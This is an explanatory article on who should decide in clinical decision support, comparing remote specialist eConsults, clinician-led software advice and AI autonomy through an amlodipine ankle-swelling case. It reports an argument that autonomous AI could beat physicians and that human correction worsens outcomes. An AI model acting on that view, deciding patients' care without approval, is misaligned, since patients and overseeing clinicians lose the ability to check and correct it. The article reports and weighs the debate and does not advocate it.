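# Clinicians, Remote Experts and Computer Aids: Who Decides in Health Decision Support

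## The basic arrangements and terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, warnings or information about a particular patient. Telemedicine is care or medical advice given at a distance, either live or through stored messages and images. The two increasingly overlap. A specialist may answer a written question about a patient she never meets, and a chatbot may interview a patient hours before any doctor reads the result. Doctors, researchers and investors disagree about which person or program should decide what care the patient gets.

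### What happens in a consultation

A consultation starts with a person who has noticed a problem. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (US National Academies, 2015) describes what follows as a loop. The clinician takes a history (symptoms and when they began, past illnesses, current medicines), examines the patient, orders tests, and sometimes refers the patient or asks a colleague. The clinician uses the information from each step to revise a working diagnosis, which is often a list of possible conditions. The loop ends when the clinician judges the explanation good enough to act on.

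Clinicians often start treatment when a diagnosis is good enough to act on but well short of certain. The patient's response then counts as evidence about the diagnosis, so a plan needs follow-up, meaning some arrangement for finding out whether the treatment worked.

It is normal for clinicians to want advice. The Academies cite a finding by Hickner and colleagues that primary care clinicians (family doctors and others whom patients see first) are unsure which laboratory test to order in about 15% of diagnostic encounters. But an adviser who is not in the room, whether human or computer, has only the information that someone has put into the record or the message. If nobody pressed on the patient's ankle, for example, the adviser has no examination findings to use.

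### The amlodipine case

A patient with high blood pressure, for example, might ask to renew an amlodipine prescription and mention that their ankles have started to swell.

Amlodipine lowers blood pressure by relaxing and widening the blood vessels. Britain's NHS, in *Amlodipine*, lists swelling of the ankles, feet and legs first among the common side effects. The risk rises with the dose. According to the US label text on DrugCentral, an online drug database, swelling affected 1.8% of trial patients on 2.5 mg a day, 3.0% on 5 mg and 10.8% on 10 mg, against 0.6% on placebo. Taken at face value, those figures mean that the drug accounts for about 17 of every 18 cases at the top dose. The drug accounts for a smaller share of cases in the label's figures for women. Swelling affected 14.6% of women on the drug and 5.1% of those on placebo, so roughly a third of the women's cases would have happened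 anyway.

Among the other causes, heart failure is the main concern here. The heart pumps too weakly, and fluid collects in the legs. The NHS warns that amlodipine may not suit people with heart failure. Amlodipine is a calcium channel blocker, and the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing peripheral oedema caused by calcium channel blockers* lists heart failure as a risk factor for drug-caused swelling. The drug and heart failure can therefore both contribute to swelling in the same patient.

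A few questions can help distinguish swelling caused by the drug from swelling with other causes. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service, swelling from the drug usually affects both legs equally, does not hurt at first, gets worse towards evening, and begins weeks to months after the patient starts the drug or moves to a higher dose. Patients typically do not have breathlessness with it. If a patient has one swollen leg or new breathlessness, the clinician needs to ask about other causes.

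If the drug is the cause, the clinician can suggest raising the legs or wearing compression stockings, lower the dose, or switch to another drug. The Specialist Pharmacy Service advises against diuretics ("water tablets") because they remove excess fluid from the body, whereas this swelling comes from fluid pooling as the vessels widen. However, *Magnitude of and Characteristics Associated With the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blocker–Induced...*, a cohort study of 1.2 million people who had started a drug of amlodipine's type, found excessive use of loop diuretics, a strong kind, especially among patients on high doses. Pharmacologists call the use of a second drug to treat a side effect of the first a prescribing cascade.

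Other mistakes are less obvious. One is telling the patient to stop the tablets at once, since the NHS warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous. Another is renewing the prescription without comment, because a patient with uncomfortable ankles may simply take fewer tablets.

### Advice at a distance

The WHO's *Consolidated telemedicine implementation guide* (2022) divides telemedicine by timing. In live (synchronous) telemedicine, both parties are present at once, by video or telephone. In asynchronous telemedicine, also called store-and-forward, one party sends information and the other reads it later. *Asynchronous direct-to-consumer telehealth*, a page from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives as examples a text message that a clinician answers within a set period, a photograph and an uploaded laboratory result. In a third form, remote monitoring, a device at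 home sends readings to the care team. For the amlodipine patient, the device would be a blood-pressure cuff. HHS's *How can I use remote patient monitoring?* explains that if a reading looks wrong, the team may ask for another one, book a visit or change the plan.

For the patient with swollen ankles, a doctor on a video call can ask about breathlessness and hear the answer straight away. With stored messages, each missing fact requires another exchange, and the reader must either wait for it or decide without it. But nobody needs an appointment, and the reader has time to look things up.

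WHO also distinguishes telemedicine between a patient and a health worker from telemedicine between two health workers. It recommends the patient-facing kind only as a complement to other care. The main asynchronous form between clinicians is the electronic consultation, or eConsult. As Peprah and Walter describe it in *eConsult for Provider-to-Provider Consultation*, a primary care clinician sends a question and a specialist reviews it and writes back a recommendation. The specialist usually does not see the patient.

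### Three kinds of computer aid

The oldest kind of computer aid is the written rule. A person writes a condition and a response, and the software applies the response to every record that meets the condition. For example, a rule could warn the prescriber whenever a patient on amlodipine also takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that the NHS lists among the medicines that may not mix well with amlodipine. Anyone can read such a rule and dispute it, but the rule doesn't account for anything its writer left out.

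To build a statistical prediction program, developers give it many past records or images, along with what happened to those patients, and it finds patterns that nobody specified in advance. For a new patient, it returns a number, such as the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or of readmission to hospital. Somebody has to choose the number at which an alarm goes off.

Large language models are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text. They can hold a conversation, summarise a patient's record and propose diagnoses or plans. A rule or risk score needs its inputs in a fixed form, but a language model can prompt a patient to say when a swelling began and extract useful information from a rambling answer. Its own answers can be wrong even when they are fluent and well organised.

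US regulation makes only one distinction here. *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), from the federal health IT office (ONC), classes most rule-based tools as "evidence-based" support and all tools that learn from data, including language models, as "predictive" support. Federally certified record systems must have 13 fields of background information for an evidence-based tool and 31 for a predictive one, covering matters such as how the developer built and tested it. The larger number makes sense, since nobody can check a learned model by reading it. Developers judge whether their own product meets the definition of predictive support; according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the agency does not assess individual algorithms for this.

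The single line is reasonable for disclosure but too coarse for the question of who decides, because a language model can take over most of the talking in a consultation, while a sepsis score cannot interview anyone.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test or program identifies as having it. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it identifies as not having it.

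Suppose 1,000 patients on amlodipine report swollen ankles and 50 of them have heart failure. A program reads their records and raises an alarm for some of the patients.

| | Heart failure (50 patients) | No heart failure (950 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Program raises an alarm | 45 | 190 |
| Program stays silent | 5 | 760 |

The program's sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%, and its specificity is 760 out of 950, or 80%. Even so, only 45 of its 235 alarms are real, about one in five. If heart failure were rarer, with 10 cases in the 1,000, the same program would raise 207 alarms and 9 would be real, or one in 23. Its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but the group would have fewer true cases and more healthy people who could set off false alarms.

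People, including clinicians, get this wrong in practice. The National Academies mention studies of errors in which a low-risk patient's false positive on an HIV screening test was mistaken for an actual infection.

Changing the alarm threshold to improve one of these figures worsens the other. Lowering it will let the program catch some of the 5 patients it missed, but will also produce more than 190 false alarms. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted visit, which data can't settle. A language model's free-text answer has no sensitivity or specificity until somebody reduces it to a yes or a no, which is partly why studies of language models use so many different measures.

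### Who has the last word

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it or audits a sample afterwards. A system is autonomous if its decision takes effect without a person approving that case. The American Medical Informatics Association's *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible* presents these as a scale of decreasing oversight and calls the end with the least oversight "human out of the loop".

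The terms overlap a little. A system with a human on the loop is also autonomous in the sense just given, because an auditor may not see the case until after the pharmacy has handed over the tablets, so the audit mainly protects later patients.

Four arrangements have serious supporters, and the amlodipine request would go through each of them differently:

- A remote specialist reads the treating clinician's written question and recommends what to do about the drug, and the treating clinician puts the recommendation into effect.
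- The treating clinician decides, with software at hand that warns of the side effect or suggests a lower dose.
- An AI system interviews the patient and drafts a plan, and an overseeing physician decides later by approving, editing or rejecting it.
- The computer decides by itself whether to renew the prescription, change it or send the patient to a doctor, and nobody approves that particular case.

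A licensed person signs in the first three arrangements. A clinician asks the patient about breathlessness in the first two, but the AI asks in the third, so the physician who signs there depends on questions that somebody else chose.

### The ladder of evidence

Studies of these arrangements measure quite different things, and it helps to rank the results by how close they come to the patient's health.

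Simulated cases are the most basic kind of test. Clinicians or programs work through written case descriptions, or actors play patients from prepared scripts while examiners rate the consultation (medical schools call this an OSCE). Results are easy to compare because everyone faces the same case and the examiners have agreed on a good answer beforehand. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, likens studies of AI on hard reasoning tasks to licensing exams, because both isolate reasoning and do not reflect the breadth or depth of practice. A real patient with swollen ankles may not remember when the swelling began, whereas an actor gives the history in the script.

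The next level up is agreement with reviewers. A clinician looks at what the system recommended for a real patient and either endorses it or does not. The agreement rate measures how often reviewers endorse the recommendations, not how often the recommendations are right. In the diuretic cascade, for example, if many doctors would have prescribed the diuretic themselves, a program that recommends it will have a high agreement rate with them even though the drug does little for the patient's ankles.

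Process measures record what people did, such as whether the clinician lowered the dose or ordered the right test, and how long the patient waited for an answer. Patient outcomes are the top level, and for this patient would include whether the swelling went down and whether a stroke or a hospital stay followed. Blood pressure is hard to place at either level, since it is a fact about the patient's body but matters mostly because it predicts strokes and heart attacks. The distinction between process and outcome is much older than medical AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, Ranji points to Avedis Donabedian's triad, the traditional basis for assessing the quality of care. Its third element is structure, meaning the staff, equipment and organisation.

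A good result on one rung does not guarantee a good result on the next. The clinician may ignore correct advice, or may lower the dose and find that the patient stops taking the tablets anyway. Testing at the top rung is also slow and expensive. Strokes are uncommon enough that a trial needs thousands of patients and years to detect a difference, and by then the developer may have replaced the model under test.

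In August 2026 the American Medical Association published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), which keeps clinical judgment and accountability with physicians. Axios reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the association's chief executive insisted physicians "have to be in the loop". The same week, in the association's journal, *JAMA*, Emanuel and Khosla argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that AI alone is likely to give better care in the thinking parts of medicine than physicians, whether or not they use AI. They also argued that humans who step in to correct the AI's errors are likely to make the results worse.

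## The view that remote human experts should give the advice

Supporters of this arrangement start from the shortage of specialists. Most places have somebody who can take a history and write a prescription, but far fewer have a cardiologist or a rheumatologist, so patients wait. *Specialists Triaging Referrals to eConsult* (Ali, Mukerji and colleagues, 2025) cites a Canadian study in which the median wait to see a specialist was 78 days. Supporters argue that much of what those patients are waiting for is a few minutes of judgement from someone who has seen the problem many times, and who can often give it without the patient in the room. The computer only sends the question to a person who can answer it and files the reply.

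The argument is most convincing in remote places. Between August 2014 and April 2016, 15 family doctors in Nunavut, in the Canadian Arctic, sent written questions about 165 patients. According to *Improving access to specialists in remote communities*, 55 specialists in 31 specialty groups answered them, half within 0.9 days. A territory with so few doctors could hardly employ 31 kinds of specialist. The answers also took the specialists little time, and 38% of the answers took under ten minutes.

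The treating clinician still decides. She can examine the patient and will see them again, so the specialist supplies only the knowledge she lacks.

### An eConsult step by step

Suppose the amlodipine patient sees a family doctor in Ontario, who finds both ankles swollen and isn't sure the drug is the cause. *The Ontario Electronic Consultation (eConsult) Service* (Guglani, Liddy and colleagues, 2022) describes what the doctor would do next.

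The clinician logs in to a secure website and types her question. A useful question specifies what she needs to decide, such as whether 10 mg of amlodipine could explain six weeks of swelling and what to prescribe instead. If she writes only "Swollen ankles, please advise", the specialist has to guess what she wants to know.

She then attaches the evidence, most importantly her examination findings, but also blood-pressure readings, the list of medicines, kidney tests and perhaps a photograph. How easily she can send this material depends on the local systems. The Californian service studied in *Evaluating the Impact of an eConsult Platform on Specialty Care Access* (Thind, Maddalena and colleagues, 2025) was not connected to any one record system, so doctors had to upload notes and pictures themselves. At Stanford, specialists have written templates listing what they need to know for each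 kind of question. Keeping the templates up to date takes a lot of work, and *Asking the Right Questions* (2025) tested whether language models could write them. Writing templates goes a little beyond carrying and sorting information, since choosing what to ask is part of a specialist's skill.

Next comes routing. The doctor either picks a specialist by name or picks a specialty and lets the service's staff find someone.

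The specialist gets a notification and has a week to answer, ask for more information or recommend an appointment. For this patient, a cardiologist might agree that the drug is the likely cause, suggest a lower dose or a different tablet, and say which findings should prompt tests for heart failure. The two doctors can write back and forth until the family doctor is satisfied, though they seldom need to. *The impact of electronic consultation on a Canadian tertiary care pediatric specialty referral system* (Lai, Liddy and colleagues, 2018) found that 92.4% of 1,064 eConsults at a children's hospital needed no further question from either side.

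In some services, the exchange ends after the specialist's first reply. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* (Peeters, Muris and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch scheme in which the specialist sends a single letter. Specialists seem to compensate by covering several possibilities in that letter, with a probable diagnosis, a drug to try, and a referral if the drug fails. The family doctors asked 2,457 questions and received 3,335 pieces of advice.

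The family doctor then decides whether to act on the advice. When Dutch specialists advised referring the patient, family doctors did so in only 56.9% of cases. Some of the patients who weren't referred may have improved or declined to go, but the figure suggests that family doctors don't treat the advice as binding.

Finally, someone has to record the exchange. The Dutch service stores it where both doctors can see it, so a clinician who meets the patient next year can find out why the tablets changed. In Ontario, the family doctor must complete a short survey before closing the case, on whether the reply changed her plan and whether it affected her decision to refer. Surveys like this are the most common way researchers have measured the effect of eConsults on referrals.

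The amlodipine patient may not have needed a cardiologist. About 41% of Ontario replies confirmed a plan the family doctor already had in mind, and the NHS's public pharmacy guidance on this side effect covers most of what the cardiologist would write. The cardiologist's judgement is more useful when the cause of the symptoms is unclear, for instance if the patient has been a little short of breath on the stairs but also has asthma.

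### A named specialist or a pool

Ontario is a good place to compare the two kinds of routing, because its doctors can use either on the same website. Guglani and colleagues compared the results for the 26,121 eConsults that doctors submitted there between October 2018 and September 2019, 65% of which went to a pool.

| | Named specialist | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reply | 0.99 days | 1.14 days |
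| Mean specialist time billed | 21.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Reply gave a new or additional course of action | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Referral considered, then avoided | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Referral not considered, but prompted by the reply | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Cases cancelled or declined | 2.9% | 4.4% |

The differences are small, and the comparison wasn't fair because the doctors chose the route for each case and may have saved their harder questions for specialists they knew.

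Pools grew by 66% during the year, compared with 6% for named specialists. A pool can open with two specialists, its staff can spread the work evenly, and a newly qualified doctor needs no contacts to use it. But a family doctor may want a specialist who already knows the patient, or who will see the patient later if written advice isn't enough. Of the 20 busiest specialties, only psychiatry and internal medicine had most of their questions sent to a named specialist.

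Supporters of this arrangement suppose that a clerk or a program can sort the questions, which is true if any available cardiologist would answer about as well as one chosen for the question. The Ontario figures support this, but they are based on the asking doctors' opinions of the replies. A doctor who needs a specialist's help is poorly placed to judge whether another specialist would have given a slightly better answer.

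### Do eConsults reduce referrals?

Governments and insurers hope that written advice will shorten the queue for appointments, so most researchers have counted avoided referrals. Liddy, Drosinis and Keely (2016), in *Electronic consultation systems*, reviewed 36 studies and found that avoided referrals ranged from 12% to 84%. None of the studies reported a clinical outcome. Vimalananda, Orlander and colleagues (2020), in *Electronic consultations (E-consults) and their outcomes*, called the evidence modest and worried that, with so many favourable results, unfavourable ones might have gone unpublished.

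The largest of these reviews, *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care* (Peeters, Reichel and colleagues, 2024), covers 72 studies, only two of them randomised trials. The share of patients not referred after an eConsult ranged from 18% to 97.5%. On GRADE, a standard scale for how far to trust a body of evidence, the reviewers rated the evidence low for avoided referrals and very low for waiting and response times. The studies differed so much that the reviewers didn't calculate an average.

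Part of the spread comes from different uses of the word "avoided". An eConsult can end in four ways, depending on whether the doctor had planned to refer the patient and whether the patient then saw the specialist. A referral is avoided only if the doctor had planned it and the patient didn't go. In an earlier Dutch study of internal medicine, which the reviewers include, 81.2% of patients did not see the specialist after 1,250 eConsults. But the doctors had never planned to refer 32.5% of the patients, so the avoided share was 48.7%. About 5% went to hospital because of the eConsult, and a fair count would subtract them from that share.

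Even the 48.7% figure depends on what the doctor would have done without the service, which nobody can observe. In Ontario, the doctor reports this after reading the reply, and a doctor who has just received helpful advice may well remember being closer to referring than she was. Saying that she would have referred is also easier than referring, which takes a letter and a conversation with the patient and may prompt second thoughts. Some referrals counted as avoided may only have been delayed, since studies in the 2024 review followed patients for periods ranging from 28 days to a year.

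The Dutch service provides a better measure of avoided referrals because family doctors must say when they submit an eConsult, before any reply, whether they would have referred the patient. Peeters and colleagues then checked hospital records for six months. Across 2,183 eConsults in six departments, 36.8% of referrals were avoided and 11.9% were extra, a net reduction of about one patient in four. That is well below Ontario's headline figure of just over half, although the two services also differ in other ways.

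Hospital records can also mislead. Thind and colleagues checked 2,505 Californian eConsults from 2022 against insurance claims. The patients were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Specialists recommended a visit in person in 84% of dermatology cases, 90% of lung cases and 95% of urology cases. Yet among patients who needed an appointment, 57% in dermatology and 71% in both lung and urology cases had authorisation for one but no paid claim for a visit. A study that counted every patient without a visit as an avoided referral would count these people as successes, though many of them probably needed a specialist and never saw one. All five authors had worked for the company that helps run the platform, which makes these unfavourable results more believable. The insurer had built the eConsult into its process for authorising referrals, and many family doctors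 treated it as a step required to get an appointment. Only about a quarter to a third of the exchanges contained any advice.

A trial can estimate what doctors would have done without the service. Liddy, Moroz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the impact of a multispecialty electronic consultation service*, randomly assigned 113 Ontario family doctors either to get immediate access to eConsult or to wait a year. Referrals per 100 patients fell by 20% among doctors with access and by 15% among those waiting. A study of only the doctors with access would have credited the service with the whole 20% fall. The referral rate with access was 0.94 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.03), so the service might have cut referrals by 15% or raised them by 3%. The trial was too small to show whether the service reduced referrals, and its 113 participants were volunteers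 from 12,723 invited doctors.

The most ambitious attempt since then is a Maastricht study by Peeters, Muris and colleagues, *Effect of a Multi-specialty E-consultation Service on Hospital Referrals* (*Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 2026). They looked at overall referrals rather than individual cases, using all referrals from 56 family practices, with about 190,000 patients, to 11 specialties at one hospital between 2015 and 2023. The specialties began offering eConsults at different dates from 2016 to 2020. For each specialty, the researchers estimated the monthly trend in referrals before and after its start date, then compared the change with that in a national sample of over 400 practices that had made little or no use of eConsults. They needed this comparison because referrals could have risen or fallen everywhere for unrelated reasons, such as the pandemic.

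In internal medicine, referrals grew by 0.97% a month before eConsults arrived and shrank by 0.59% a month afterwards, a change of 1.56 percentage points. The national trend also fell, by 0.88 points. The region's fall was therefore 0.68 points larger, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). In surgery and neurology, the monthly growth rate of referrals rose by about 1.75 points each after eConsults arrived, while the national trends barely changed. The researchers doubt that eConsults caused this, since those departments received so few. None of the effects remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 11 specialties, and they conclude that no specialty had a clinically meaningful fall in referrals.

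This result is weaker evidence against eConsults than it first appears. Family doctors sent only 1.3 eConsults for every 100 surgical referrals. If the case-by-case results for general surgery are right, those would prevent about 0.3 referrals, too few for any study of this kind to detect. Internal medicine is a better test because it had about 22 eConsults per 100 referrals. The earlier Dutch figures for that department imply a net reduction of around 10 referrals per 100, which should be large enough to detect. The referral trend did change in the expected direction, but not clearly more than it did elsewhere. So eConsults may well save visits for the patients they concern, but the region used too few of them to shorten many queues.

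Reducing referrals may be the wrong goal. Peeters and colleagues point out that many referrals are necessary, and that routine data can't distinguish these from unnecessary ones. Speed is the better argument for eConsults. In the Dutch case-by-case study, the median reply took one working day, while patients who went on to see the specialist waited a median of 31 days. Nobody has shown how much the faster answer improves patients' health.

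### Advice in place of an appointment

In an ordinary eConsult, the family doctor chooses to ask for written advice. Under a scheme tried in Ottawa, a specialist who opens a referral can choose to send back advice, either instead of an appointment or for use while the patient waits for one. Specialists there had already been putting advice into rejection letters, but they weren't paid for it and family doctors could overlook it.

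The specialist may convert a referral only if the question is clear and not urgent, someone in the community can act on the answer, and the recommendations fall within a family doctor's competence. From November 2022 to October 2023, specialists converted 930 of 16,880 referrals, or 5.5%. The advice replaced the appointment for 656 patients. Endocrinologists converted 12.1% of their referrals and urologists 1.5%. Ali and colleagues had expected more, since American schemes have converted 13% to 25%. They think some referral letters contained too little information for the specialist to give an answer, because the family doctor had wanted an appointment, not advice.

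Advice usually arrived within a day. Of the family doctors who received only advice, just 18% returned a survey. Over 80% of these respondents found the conversion acceptable, while 16% had concerns about patient safety. The researchers did not check whether the patients later went to emergency departments. Most respondents reported an extra 5 to 10 minutes of work. Two had referred patients with suspected polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition that causes aching shoulders and hips. One found the advice helpful, but the other complained of receiving "a 3-page crash course" and called the refusal totally unacceptable.

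England has a similar service on a much larger scale, called Advice and Guidance, which dates from 2015. Family doctors made around 318,000 requests a month in the first three months of 2026, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. Almost 135,000 requests were "diverted" in January, which means, according to the Nuffield Trust's *Will specialist advice and guidance reduce the waiting list for planned care*, that the patient did not join the waiting list. These figures will change because hospitals report outcomes late, and NHS England's *Specialist advice activity data* advises caution about their quality. As with the Dutch and Californian counts, a diverted request is not quite the same as an avoided referral, because some of these patients would never have joined the list and others may join it later.

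Family doctors now have less choice about asking for advice. The 2026 contract for family practices requires them to use the service "prior to or in place of a planned care referral" where clinically appropriate. The TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Elective Single Point of Access clinical toolkit* (2026), a bulletin from an NHS library, reports that hospitals were asked to have consultants (senior specialists) lead the review of all requests and non-urgent referrals in ten specialties by October 2026, excluding suspected cancers. Critics call this rationing. The Department of Health and Social Care's *how advice and guidance is helping to cut waiting times for patients* (2026) denies this and says that family doctors still make the clinical decisions, so a patient who needs a referral will get one.

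That assurance is easier to accept when a doctor requests advice than when a specialist sends back a referral with advice attached. A family doctor who makes a referral has already decided that the patient should see a specialist. She can insist, but she then has to argue with someone who knows more about the disease but less about the patient. BJGP Life's *Episode 247* (2026), a podcast on a study of why clinicians use the service, describes them as willing to use it when they expect prompt, good replies, but wary of hospitals passing hospital work to family practices.

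The safety record is unclear. The *Interim report* (2026) from HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, found strong support for the service where it worked well, but also specific concerns about expanding it. Healthcare Today's *Reevaluation of NHS advice and guidance services needed* (2026) reports that HSSIB recommended a rapid evaluation. HSJ's *All Waiting lists articles* reports that a watchdog linked the policy to two patient deaths and called for a pause. HSSIB also acknowledges that patients suffer harm while waiting for appointments. This harm is harder to trace to any one decision, but deaths like these need to be weighed against it.

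### What a written account or a photograph loses

A photograph of the amlodipine patient's ankles would show that they are swollen, but not whether pressing them with a thumb leaves a dent. It also would not show the neck veins, which can bulge in heart failure, and the cardiologist may not realise that nobody checked them.

Skin disease ought to suit this method best, since so much of the diagnosis is visual. A Cochrane review by Chuchu, Dinnes and colleagues (2018), *Teledermatology for diagnosing skin cancer in adults*, pooled four studies of diagnosis from photographs. Sensitivity was 94.9%, so remote dermatologists recognised nearly all the cancers. Specificity was 84.3%, but its confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 96.8%, so it is unclear how many harmless moles they would have called malignant. The few direct comparisons with examination in person suggested similar accuracy. Some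 disagreement between the two methods is normal, because dermatologists who examine the same patient in person also disagree with each other. A more practical weakness is that a remote dermatologist sees only the mole that somebody chose to photograph, while a dermatologist in the clinic may find a worse one elsewhere on the patient's body.

Emergencies need a live link, and a stroke trial provides a rare measure of how much it helps to see the patient. In STRokE DOC, Meyer and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 222 patients with suspected stroke to a remote specialist who either saw them by video or heard a bedside doctor describe them by telephone. The decision was whether to give a clot-dissolving drug, which can save brain tissue or cause a fatal bleed. Reviewers later judged the decision correct for 98% of the video patients and 82% of the telephone patients, so seeing the patient evidently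 helped specialists decide. But the two groups were doing about equally well after 90 days, so the much better decisions did not visibly improve recovery.

Results from intensive care have been less encouraging. In the TELESCOPE trial (2024), Pereira and colleagues randomised 30 Brazilian intensive care units to either usual care or daily ward rounds with a remote specialist by video. Patients stayed an average of 8.1 days with the remote specialist and 7.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance, and hospital deaths did not fall. The specialist could make recommendations, but the local team needed the staff and equipment to carry them out.

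### Could a program write the reply?

The case for remote human experts assumes that nobody can automate the specialist's judgement. Hart (2026), in *International Telemedicine Program*, offers one of the few comparisons of human and AI advice on real questions. An American charity links more than 100 volunteer physicians in the US with about 1,350 clinicians in Africa, many of them clinical officers, who treat patients without being doctors. Hart took 50 of their consultations, removed identifying details, and entered each case description, without further instructions, into OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from medical literature. He then noted which elements appeared in the tool's response and in the volunteer's original response.

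| | Volunteer physicians | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses, or a working diagnosis | 12 (24%) | 41 (82%) |
| Next diagnostic steps | 42 (84%) | 50 (100%) |
| Immediate treatment | 29 (58%) | 50 (100%) |
| Warning signs ("red flags") | 4 (8%) | 26 (52%) |
| Concerns about management or follow-up | 9 (18%) | 37 (74%) |

Hart concludes that the AI is good at completeness and safety checks, while physicians supply judgement about what is feasible locally. The table supports the claim about the AI, at least if completeness means mentioning things, but not the claim about physicians, because he didn't measure whether their advice suited Kenyan clinics better. He also didn't measure whether either set of advice was right. A response earns credit for immediate treatment even if the treatment is wrong or the best plan was to wait for a test. Volunteers writing to a colleague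 may also leave out warnings they think are obvious.

In 34 of the 50 cases, the clinician had asked for other possible causes of the patient's illness. Only 12 of all the physicians' replies contained a list of diagnoses or even a single working diagnosis, so at least 22 of those 34 clinicians did not get what they had asked for. OpenEvidence gave a list or a working diagnosis in at least 25 of the 34. The volunteer physicians were presumably busy, and a short reply from a good doctor can be worth more than a long one from a program. But real remote experts also answer in the time they have, so supporters of this arrangement should compare AI with those replies, not with what a specialist could write given more time.

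One compromise is for an AI to draft the eConsult reply and the specialist to correct it. The closest evidence comes from doctors' replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 on AI drafts. Raters often judged the drafts to be as good as clinicians' own messages, or better. In real clinics, however, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them before sending. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, sent longer replies, and were no quicker to write them.

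GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models should need less correction. Reading time may be harder to reduce. To check a draft about swollen ankles, a specialist has to read the family doctor's question and attachments, as she would without the draft, and then read the draft as well. Many eConsults already take her less than ten minutes, so a draft can't save her much typing.

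## The view that the clinician decides and the computer advises

A family doctor who is unsure about a prescription can write to a specialist and get an answer the next day, or she can get advice from a program while the patient is still in the room. The program can warn, suggest or look things up, but the doctor chooses the treatment and is responsible for the result. Computers have mostly worked this way in medicine since the 1970s, and the main American medical associations want to keep it that way.

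### The medical associations' position

In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the principle that AI should serve as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that they told the association to press for laws that would regulate, rather than ban, autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including ones that diagnose or prescribe. Such a tool would have to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician, and its developer would need auditable data on safety and effectiveness. Read literally, these conditions would let a doctor direct a program to renew amlodipine for her own stable patients, but would rule out a program that patients could use without a doctor's involvement.

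The framework that the AMA published in August is broader. It gives physicians five "enduring responsibilities":

- Preserve trust through human connection. Physicians help patients interpret information, live with uncertainty and make decisions.
- Demonstrate and promote clinical judgment. They weigh the evidence and the competing risks against one patient's circumstances, preferences and goals, and they are accountable for the decision.
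- Lead the evolution of medical practice. They help settle which work stays with physicians and which can safely pass to other staff, to patients or to technology.
- Steward the responsible use of technology. They help define where human oversight is essential, and step in when a tool fails a particular patient.
- Advance the profession. They train new doctors who have enough expertise of their own to oversee the machines.

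The AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* summarizes the framework, which the association calls an initial direction, and leaves the details for later. The AMA accepts that some work will pass from doctors to machines, and wants doctors to have a large say in which work does. Doctors know a lot about what could go wrong, but they also have a stake in the decision.

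Bruce (2026) reported in Becker's Hospital Review that the AMA's October framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) requires AI to earn clinical authority through evidence. In November, the association set a limit on that authority, which it summed up in the title of *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, takes a similar view. The ACP (2024) said that AI should enhance human intelligence, not supplant it, and it published a longer ethics paper in August 2026. RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026) reproduces the paper's four positions: AI must support the relationship between patient and physician; physicians must keep up the skills of caring while learning to use AI well; AI must not replace physicians' independent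 judgement; and physicians must look for and reduce bias in algorithms. According to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), the college would accept autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only where a clinician can always step in. A routine amlodipine renewal might qualify, but probably not for a patient with newly swollen ankles. In October, the two associations and four other physician bodies issued a joint statement on "augmented intelligence", which the ACP published. They prefer that term because it implies a human still does some of the thinking.

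The associations' reasons come down to context, patients' values, accountability and trust.

The argument from context is that a clinician in the room can press on the patient's ankles to check for swelling and notice shortness of breath. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His example supports the argument because chest pain needs an examination and quick tests. The argument is much weaker for a prescription renewal request sent as a written message, because the doctor reading it can't examine the patient either.

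Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the ACP's view that AI cannot appreciate what matters to a patient over time, or form a therapeutic alliance (the working bond between patient and clinician). For example, one patient might put up with swollen ankles from a blood-pressure drug because her last one made her dizzy, while another who stands all day at work might want to switch. A program could include questions about this, but a doctor who has known the patient for ten years may not need to ask.

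The ACP also argues that AI cannot be accountable to patients. A doctor can lose her licence or face a lawsuit. Greater accuracy won't change this, but a legislature could by making developers liable.

A survey cited in the ACP paper weakens the argument from trust. Nearly 60% of the Americans surveyed were uncomfortable with the idea of their own physician relying on AI. The associations recommend that physicians use AI, so the survey is poor evidence that patients want this arrangement. This discomfort may be why the ACP advises doctors to err on the side of disclosing AI use to patients.

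The ACP also worries about deskilling, which means losing a skill by relying on a machine to do the work. It considers this an ethical matter because patients come to harm when the system errs and the physician can no longer tell. Programs that only advise may cause deskilling too, as well as autonomous AI. A doctor who takes good advice from a program every day for ten years may lose the ability to spot bad advice.

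### MYCIN

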